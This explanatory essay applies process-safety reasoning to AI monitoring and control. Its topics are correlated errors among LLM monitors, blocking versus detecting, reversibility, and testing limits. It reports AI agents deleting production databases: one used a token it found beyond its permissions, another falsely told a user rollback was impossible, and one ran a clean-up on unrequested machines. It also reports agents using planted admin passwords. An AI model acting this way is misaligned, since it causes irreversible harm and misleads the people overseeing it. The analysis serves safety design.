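After Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of British regulators and industry specialists, wrote in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) that a protection layer has to be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm alone is not an effective layer, because someone has to respond to it and have a valve to close. In the simplest form of the analysis, an independent layer shares no sensor, valve or person with another layer or with the event that started the trouble. A layer is auditable if the site can keep showing that it works, through functional tests for equipment and through exercises and records for people.

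Many AI monitors would do badly on these tests. A monitor is not a separate layer if it uses the same data as the AI it checks and sends its warnings to an operator whom the analyst has already counted as a layer.

The process industry also limits how much risk reduction a site can claim for an operator. Its standard, IEC 61511, applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. The 2003 guidance to IEC 61511, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), lets a site claim that an operator's response to an alarm cuts the risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, the site must design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, sets the same limit.

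A factor of 10 corresponds to a 90% catch rate. If the pharmacist's rate falls to 70%, the factor is only about 3. To claim even a factor of 10, the site has to document the operator's response, show that there is enough time for it and train the operator. Chambers's 2016 talk, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, listed cases in which HSE would reject the claim: the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, shuts the plant down through another layer's valve, or has other demands on their time. When HSE reviewed early studies of tank overfilling after Buncefield, it found that analysts had been over-optimistic about human error, counted some operators' contributions twice and made no allowance for common causes of equipment failure.

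### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake by the technician who maintains them, both fail together about once in 1,000 demands.

Engineers usually represent this with the beta-factor model. They split a component's failures into a fraction β that comes from a shared cause and a fraction 1 − β that is independent. If each of two layers fails with probability p, then to a close approximation:

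$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Both layers fail together about 1.1 times in 1,000, eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. A third layer exposed to the same cause would reduce the rate only from 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000. More such layers could never bring it below 1.00, so with β at 0.1, adding them can improve on a single layer by at most a factor of ten.

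The value of β therefore matters a great deal, and real plants seem to do worse than engineers have assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of β between 11% and 20% for different types of equipment, where an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5% to 12%. Two valves that each fail once in 100 demands would then both fail about 1.3 times in 1,000 demands, instead of 0.6. Some installations had no common-cause failures at all for certain equipment and others had disproportionately many, so an average from elsewhere may be badly wrong for a particular site.

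The IEC guidance gives an example of a protection system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. According to the guidance, two such systems should not be credited with a factor of ten million, because they use similar technology, follow the same specification and are exposed to the same maintenance errors and lightning strikes. The guidance's preferred design pairs the first system with a much simpler one, built from a switch and relays, that achieves a factor of only 130 by itself. Multiplying the two factors gives a theoretical reduction of 430,000, and the real figure is somewhat lower. The simpler system is worth having because it shares fewer causes of failure with the first system than a second copy would.

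### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Physical separation, which can protect two valves from the same fire, can't protect two programs from the same mistake in reasoning. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same task and the system follows the majority. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

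Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

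Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

The experiment shows that the failure rates of separately written programs can't routinely be multiplied together. It doesn't give a value of β for other software, because most of the programmers had little professional experience and they all worked on one problem. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton in which several versions improved reliability usefully even though they weren't independent.

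Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained mathematically in 1985 why such programs fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program chosen at random, from all those that competent programmers might write, fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

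$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each of them, and that no program fails on anything else. A typical program then fails on one input in 100, but a typical pair fails together on one in 200, which is fifty times the rate expected if their failures were independent. This happens even though the programmers worked separately, because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

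Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to pairs of programs built by different methods. The variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so the two programs can fail together less often than independent programs would if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A designer should therefore look for a second check that tends to fail on different inputs from the first. But it is hard to prove that a check has this property. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

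### Language models that repeat each other's mistakes

Developers now commonly use one language model to judge another's output, or have a panel of models vote on it. If models from different companies made different mistakes, a panel would be an easy way to add independent layers of monitoring.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation was stronger between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Some of this agreement may arise simply because one wrong option is often closer to the truth than the others. A more accurate monitor also makes fewer errors in total, so it may still miss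 less, but its remaining errors are more likely to be ones that the monitored model makes too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

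$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The best single model roughly matched or outperformed the whole panel.

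These were difficult questions, many of which also divide people, and each model got about a third of them wrong. A monitor looking for plainly lethal commands might do much better. But the panel was also worth only two votes on another task, choosing the better of two answers. Kohli also found that human disagreement about an item explained little of the panel's shortfall. The models apparently make mistakes together on more than just the items people find hard, which is a reason to keep a person or a conventional sensor among the checks.

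Using a different kind of AI for each layer of monitoring may not be enough to stop the layers from making the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, on grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The data could not show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders.

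Superficial differences between two AI monitors do not show whether they miss the same cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured how much AI-written programs varied in syntax and meaning, which does not reveal whether the programs fail on the same inputs. Counting two AI monitors as two layers requires running both on the same dangerous cases and counting the ones that both miss.

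### Blocking an action or detecting it afterwards

A layer prevents harm only if it catches the error in time, which we have assumed so far. A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it, while a detecting monitor raises an alarm afterwards.

The protection a monitor gives depends on when it checks as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a monitor recognises 99% of fatal doses. If it checks each command before the infusion pump carries it out, one fatal dose in 100 reaches a patient. If it reads the pump's log a minute later, all 100 reach a patient, and the hospital finds out about 99 of them too late to save those patients.

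Detection helps when harm builds up over time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts how a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. That is about $10 million a minute, so a monitor that halted trading after one minute would have prevented most of the loss. The same paper describes the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which affected 8.5 million Windows computers. An alarm after the release could have protected only the computers that had not yet installed the update. When a single action does irreversible harm, such as giving a fatal dose, a monitor that only detects the action afterwards can at best prevent the next one.

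Monitoring prevents harm only if the response finishes before the harm would occur. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies the same reasoning to petrol tanks. A sensor that detects an overflow is only a partial layer of protection unless somebody can stop the flow before the vapour reaches a source of ignition. In still air, the cloud may remain explosive for some time after the flow has stopped.

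Much of the monitoring that companies and researchers build for AI only detects problems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of safeguards for machine learning in use. The safeguards often detected or documented problems but rarely linked them to a response. Some could block a faulty update before release, but this does not prevent bad decisions by a version that has already passed the check.

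Blocking delays every action and sometimes stops a good one, which can be fatal where there is no safe state.

### One hazard with three arrangements

Suppose an AI system controls the feed to a pressurised vessel. About once a year it issues a command that would burst the vessel and kill people nearby unless something intervenes.

In the first arrangement, an operator responds to an alarm that has its own sensor, and has enough time to close a separate valve. The operator fails one time in ten, which is the lowest failure rate a site can claim without designing the whole chain to IEC 61511. The second arrangement adds an AI monitor that examines each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The monitor also fails one time in ten, the limit for automatic protection that does not meet the standard. The third adds an interlock, a pressure switch that shuts off the feed through its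 own valve without software. The interlock fails once in 100 demands, at the weak end of SIL 2. AIChE uses the same figure for a relief valve in preliminary assessments.

The table gives the average number of years between bursts. The middle column uses the beta-factor model, which engineers designed for components that are similar to each other, so it is only a rough guide for a person and an AI. All three columns assume that the interlock is independent of the other two layers.

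| Arrangement | All failures independent | Operator and AI monitor share a tenth of their failures | Operator misses half of what the AI monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Operator and AI monitor | 100 | 55 | 20 |
| Operator, AI monitor and interlock | 10,000 | 5,500 | 2,000 |

The last column allows for automation bias but may underestimate it, since the readers in the Nottingham mammography study missed about 61% of the cancers that their AI tool had missed. The column also applies to an attentive operator whose monitor resembles the controlling AI and misses half of that AI's dangerous commands.

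The interlock makes bursts a hundred times rarer in every column, while adding the AI monitor to the operator makes them two to ten times rarer. With the operator and the interlock but no AI monitor, a burst would happen about once in 1,000 years. With the interlock alone, it would happen once in 100 years, which is the same as the best result for the operator and AI monitor together and less often than in their other two columns.

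This advantage depends on the interlock being independent of the other layers. Suppose the plant saves money by having all three layers read the same pressure sensor, which reads too low in one out of 200 dangerous events. All three layers then fail together in those events, and the 5,500 years in the middle column drops to about 190.

A plant that can tolerate only one burst in 50,000 years could not use any of the three arrangements as they stand. With a better interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands, the arrangement in the middle column would have one burst in 55,000 years and meet the limit. The arrangement in the last column would still have one in 20,000 years, so the plant would have to show that its operator does not simply defer to the AI monitor.

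## Limiting what an AI can do irreversibly

An interlock stops one dangerous event even if nobody has judged the AI's command correctly. Designers can also make wrong actions correctable. Reversibility depends on the surroundings as well as the action. For example, a deleted file may be recoverable from the recycle bin on one computer but permanently lost on another. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, argues that no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for an action with no exact inverse once an agent has taken it. According to the paper, the compensation needed can be reduced only by changing the tools beforehand, for example by making actions reversible by default or postponing the irreversible steps.

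*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup can therefore restore a deleted patient record but can't undo emailing one to a stranger. Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In the paper's tests with text files, it erased changes a second person had made in the meantime.

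They also sorted 536 software tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility, and put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These were draft judgements that people may well dispute. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and in 67 of the other cases the tool's actions were rated harder to undo than in the draft.

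### AI agents that deleted production data

Losing data is rarely as serious as losing a life, but recent deletions show how an ordinary error becomes irreversible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three deletions involving production databases, the live databases a business runs on.

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. In February 2026, an agent working on infrastructure for DataTalks.Club deleted the organization's database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a copy held by Amazon's support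 staff.

The third case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. An agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database. The backups were on the same storage volume, and the cloud provider, Railway, let one command wipe the whole volume without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its software to delay deletions.

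In all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because of something the agent couldn't reach. Data has been lost in other cases. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show in October. OpenAI disclosed that, during its own internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

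None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without losing anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022 and separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations, but it too includes only what somebody made public.

### Ways to keep errors correctable

Railway responded by adding a delay before the action takes effect. If a deleted database stays hidden but intact for 48 hours, the time to harm rises from seconds to two days. This works well for deletions because customers complain as soon as the data disappears, but less well for an incorrect payment scheduled for Friday, because nothing looks wrong until then.

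Staged release limits how many people or machines an error reaches before anyone notices it. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it affected, and waited, the update might have crashed only about 85,000. Utah applies the idea to AI prescribing by having physicians review fewer decisions as a pilot proceeds. Each stage has to last longer than a fault takes to appear, which is hard to arrange for a drug whose side effects take a year to show.

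Limits on dose or rate also give people more time to catch an error. Suppose 60 units of a drug would kill a patient and nurses check each patient every four hours. A pump that physically can't deliver more than 5 units an hour gives at most 20 between checks, whatever the AI commands, and would need twelve hours to deliver a fatal amount. But a patient who urgently needs 10 units an hour can't get them until someone overrides the limit. The limit must also apply to the total a patient receives, or an AI that controls two pumps can deliver twice as much.

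Backups are useful only if the system can't reach them. Kaya and colleagues ran scripts that made 22 typical mistakes on four kinds of database, and the database makers' minimum backup set-up undid every loss of protected records. They then gave six small AI models tasks with hidden hazards and no such backups. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the only thing lost was a spare copy stored beside the live data. One task, for instance, was to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the copy wasn't on it.

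An organisation can require two people to separately approve actions that no backup can reverse. This guards against one person being careless or deceived, if the second examines the action afresh instead of trusting the first approval. Approvals also take up people's attention. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless sessions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched approvals off because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents then deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary, so no harm was done, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting others. People are more likely to keep reading approval requests if the organisation limits them to the few irreversible steps.

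Physical interlocks work without human attention. On a factory robot, opening the safety gate can cut power to the motors, and no software command can restore it while the gate is open. But an interlock has to measure a simple physical quantity, so it cannot detect errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

Designers can also withhold the action. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent that by default has no network access and can edit files only in its own workspace. Withholding is harder when the job requires the dangerous action. Kaya and colleagues gave agents accounts with the minimum permissions that database makers recommend. This ended the loss of original records on two types of database but barely changed it on four others, where the accounts could still delete individual records. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents found and used an administrator's password that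 the researchers had planted, mostly after the database had rejected a request. The models were small, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones, but the PocketOS agent got around its limits in the same way.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Several of these techniques delay an action so that someone can learn more. Economists worked out the value of such a delay for decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) showed that an irreversible decision deserves extra caution if better information may arrive later. For example, a dammed valley can't be made wild again, so waiting a year to decide keeps both options open. The OECD defines the resulting quasi-option value, often just called option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires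 uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that gains 10 if the diagnosis is right, which it is 95% of the time, and loses 100 if it is wrong. Doing a further test loses 2. If the test shows that the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor withholds the treatment and nothing more is gained or lost.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
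| Wait, and the test reveals every error | 0.95 × 10 − 2 | 7.5 |
| Wait, and the test reveals half the errors | 0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 − 2 | 5.0 |
| Wait, and the test reveals nothing | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 2 | 2.5 |
| Wait, and the test reveals every error, but delay has a 4% chance of losing another 100 | 0.95 × 10 − 2 − 0.04 × 100 | 3.5 |

A perfect test is worth 5, because it removes a 5% chance of losing 100. Running the test uses up 2, so the doctor is on average 3 better off testing first than acting at once. This holds even if the doctor doesn't mind risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

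A test that reveals half the errors is still better than acting at once, but only by 0.5. That advantage would disappear if the test also wrongly stopped more than about 5% of the correct treatments. A test that reveals fewer than 40% of the errors isn't worth waiting for, even if it never stops a correct treatment. A delay is therefore not a safeguard by itself, and it makes things worse if the reviewer learns nothing during it.

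In the last row, waiting can itself cause harm, as when an untreated infection spreads. Acting at once is better when the chance of that extra loss exceeds 3%. A designer who adds a pause to an emergency system needs to estimate both this chance and the AI's error rate.

In the table, the decision is all or nothing. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions need modifying when partial steps are possible. Partial steps are usually possible with AI. For example, a hospital that tries a system on one ward may learn things it could not learn by waiting.

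### Do agents recognise irreversible actions?

If agents could tell when an action was irreversible, they could pause on their own, and people would not have to give most approvals. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those they should have refused or asked about. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

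Newer models are less likely to act on the wrong record, at least when the search results show that more than one matches. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to act on a named record, such as a flight reservation, when two records fitted the name. When the results displayed one record but included a statement that there were two, 23 of 36 earlier models acted anyway in more than half of their runs, while the newest Claude and GPT models never did. When the results showed one record and no sign of another, the newest models went ahead in at least 93% of runs. A model can't take account of a record that its tools hide, so the designer of the search has to fix this problem.

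The same team found a drawback of reversible design. When they gave 13 earlier models a way to undo the action, models that had held back acted more often. Most of those that acted usually didn't tell the user about the doubt, and a user who doesn't know that something went wrong won't know to undo it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that destructive actions in simulated workplaces fell from 2.9% of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.0% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, despite instructions on when to ask for confirmation, and a payment can be as hard to reverse as a deletion. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

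One reason for that caution is that an agent's habits can change after testing. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores, and the agents saved notes about this instruction. In later simulated tasks with high stakes, two Claude models took irreversible actions without the necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs with the notes, compared with under 1% of runs without them. A test of a freshly installed agent would have missed this change.

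Reminders seem to help if they come at the right moment. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built puzzles in which just reading a record could remove an option the agent needed later. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the harmful record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. For three of them, one general reminder prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and a reminder on every record prevented most.

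All these experiments used simulated tasks with traps that the researchers had thought of. They can expose a careless agent, but an agent that avoids every trap might still fail to recognise an irreversible step that no researcher anticipated in a hospital or power station.

### Forbidding some uses outright

If nobody can make an action reversible, and neither the AI nor a person can reliably tell when to hold back, a regulator may consider a ban. One argument for a ban is that a calculation like the one above needs a probability of error, and no such probability is available for failures that nobody has seen. If the possible loss is large enough, even a small mistake in the estimate outweighs any benefit. Case-by-case approval also relies on evidence from applicants, who want to be approved. And a ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether an AI is connected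 to a weapon's firing circuit than whether a long safety argument is sound. The ban on AI nuclear launch decisions is the best-known example.

Opponents of a ban reply that people make irreversible mistakes too, and that banning a system that makes fewer of them leads to more deaths. In terms of option value, a ban is a form of waiting. It can be worthwhile while researchers use the time to learn how the system fails, but a permanent ban that nobody reviews has all the drawbacks of waiting without the benefit of new information.

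An AI dosing system could outperform doctors on average but fail in unfamiliar ways. Suppose doctors' dosing errors kill 100 patients a year across a hospital network, and the AI's everyday errors would kill 60, saving 40 lives a year. Then a manufacturer changes a drug's concentration, and the AI misreads the new label in every hospital at once, killing 1,000 people before anyone understands why. The AI saves lives overall only if such a disaster happens less than once every 25 years on average. Even ten years without one would not show that the rate is low enough, because at exactly one every 25 years, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about two in three.

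Using the AI in only 5% of the hospitals cuts the disaster to 50 deaths, but it also cuts the benefit to 2 lives a year, so the break-even rate is still one disaster in 25 years. The hospitals can learn about the system with fewer lives at risk, but only a change in the ratio of harm to benefit would change that rate. A hard limit on doses can do this. If it reduced the disaster to 50 deaths across the whole network, and blocked enough necessary doses to reduce the benefit from 40 lives a year to 35, the AI would save lives on balance even if the disaster happened in two years out of three. A ban on the dosing system would then be hard to defend, whereas using the system without the limit would mean relying on a disaster rate that nobody knows.

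No comparable limit exists for a nuclear launch. One wrong decision could kill millions, so even an AI that made better decisions than people on average would need a failure rate far lower than anyone could demonstrate. This makes the argument for a ban much stronger. The hardest cases are those where nobody can limit the loss and people also perform badly. An example is defending a ship against many missiles at once, where a ban could lead to the crew's deaths.

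## How much testing a rare catastrophe requires

Ten years without a disaster is weak evidence that an AI dosing system will cause fewer than one every 25 years. Any attempt to show by testing that a failure rate is very low has the same problem.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, testers who see no failures can reject that value, because the system would have had to be very lucky. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies:

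$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in n trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. This approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

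Testing can easily support modest claims. The fuel depot described earlier needed a safety function that fails at most once in 220 demands, and 660 tests without a failure would show that. Showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies 90 million hours in its lifetime. Even if no failure occurred in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 33 times too high.

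Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), about software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

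They also considered whether developers could save time by fixing each bug that testing reveals and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

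Progress slows because testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

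According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 99% chance, it would need to have already run for 99,000 hours without failing.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for programs that make few decisions. A program that makes one decision a day needs far fewer test cases than one that makes ten a second. If each case takes a tenth of a second to run, testers could expect to reach the daily program's first failure in about 16 months, even at the same target. However, they would have to know the right answer to about 400 million cases. A simulator may supply those answers for a flight controller, but testing a program that sets drug doses would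 take 400 million patients whose correct dose is known, and nobody has that many.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more practical policy from the British nuclear industry. Its guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful test demands can support that figure, and other safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection.

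### Starting from prior evidence

The rule of 3/n uses only the test results, but engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a starting probability, which they update as results arrive. However, they may build in more than they know. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else.

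Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. They supposed that a developer aims for a death rate ε, one hundredth of the human rate p, and that an assessor is confident to degree θ that the developer has achieved this. The worst case consistent with that belief is that the car either only just meets the goal or is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then approximately:

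$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}$$

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US figure for 2013. They calculated the mileage for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The other two rows below follow from the formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed to show it is as safe as a human driver |
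|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the testing by three quarters, from the 275 million miles that the 3/n rule requires to 69 million. But an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road tests at all, so anyone relying on the 69 million figure has to explain the basis for its 90% starting confidence.

A good track record is unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. Here a success means a car that causes no more than one death in nine billion miles, and nobody has shown that any car meets that standard. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence,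 a simple backup system without machine learning that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, and experience with similar systems indicates how often those methods miss a fault.

A single death during testing would also raise the requirement, with 90% prior confidence, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by Zhao and colleagues' formula for tests with failures. In the worst case after a death, the car is either almost perfect or slightly too dangerous. An almost perfect car would hardly ever have killed anyone, so the death makes it more likely that the car is too dangerous.

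### What 271 million driverless miles show

In a well-known 2016 calculation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. As Zhao and colleagues recount, showing a death rate 20% below the human one would take nearly 5 billion miles, because it is harder to tell two similar rates apart.

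Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost as far as the first of these distances. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
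|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

This is strong evidence about injuries. Even the count of three serious crashes is enough to show a large reduction, because a fleet that averaged more than about nine over this distance would rarely have had so few, and nine is still 85% below 58. Outside researchers also found one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

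The comparison is with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. A city that wants to know whether Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver would need a stricter benchmark, but Waymo points out that no public data exist for taxis or ride-hailing.

The same mileage shows much less about deaths. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance at the 2013 national rate. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not report them separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The rule of 3/n and its equivalents for larger counts give the following bounds.

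| Deaths in 271.3 million miles, if there had been | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even a record with no deaths would only just rule out a rate above the human rate of 1.09, and with one death the true rate could still be 60% higher than that. The comparison is rough because the national figure also includes freeways and rural roads. None of this suggests that Waymo's cars kill more people than human drivers do. A car that causes 95% fewer serious crashes probably also causes fewer deaths, but that conclusion relies on the usual link between serious and fatal crashes. The link might not hold for a driverless car that avoided nearly all ordinary crashes but had a rare fault that caused deadly ones.

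The gap is far larger for the aviation target of one in a billion hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. If there had been no deaths in that time, the bound would be roughly one death in 3.6 million hours, about 280 times the aviation target.

### What a clean record assumes

All these calculations assume the trials resemble future use. Suppose a car on city streets meets a certain hazard once every 100 million miles and kills someone in one out of ten encounters. This adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, too few to notice. If the hazard is a hundred times more common on another kind of road, the same car will cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles there, nine times the human average.

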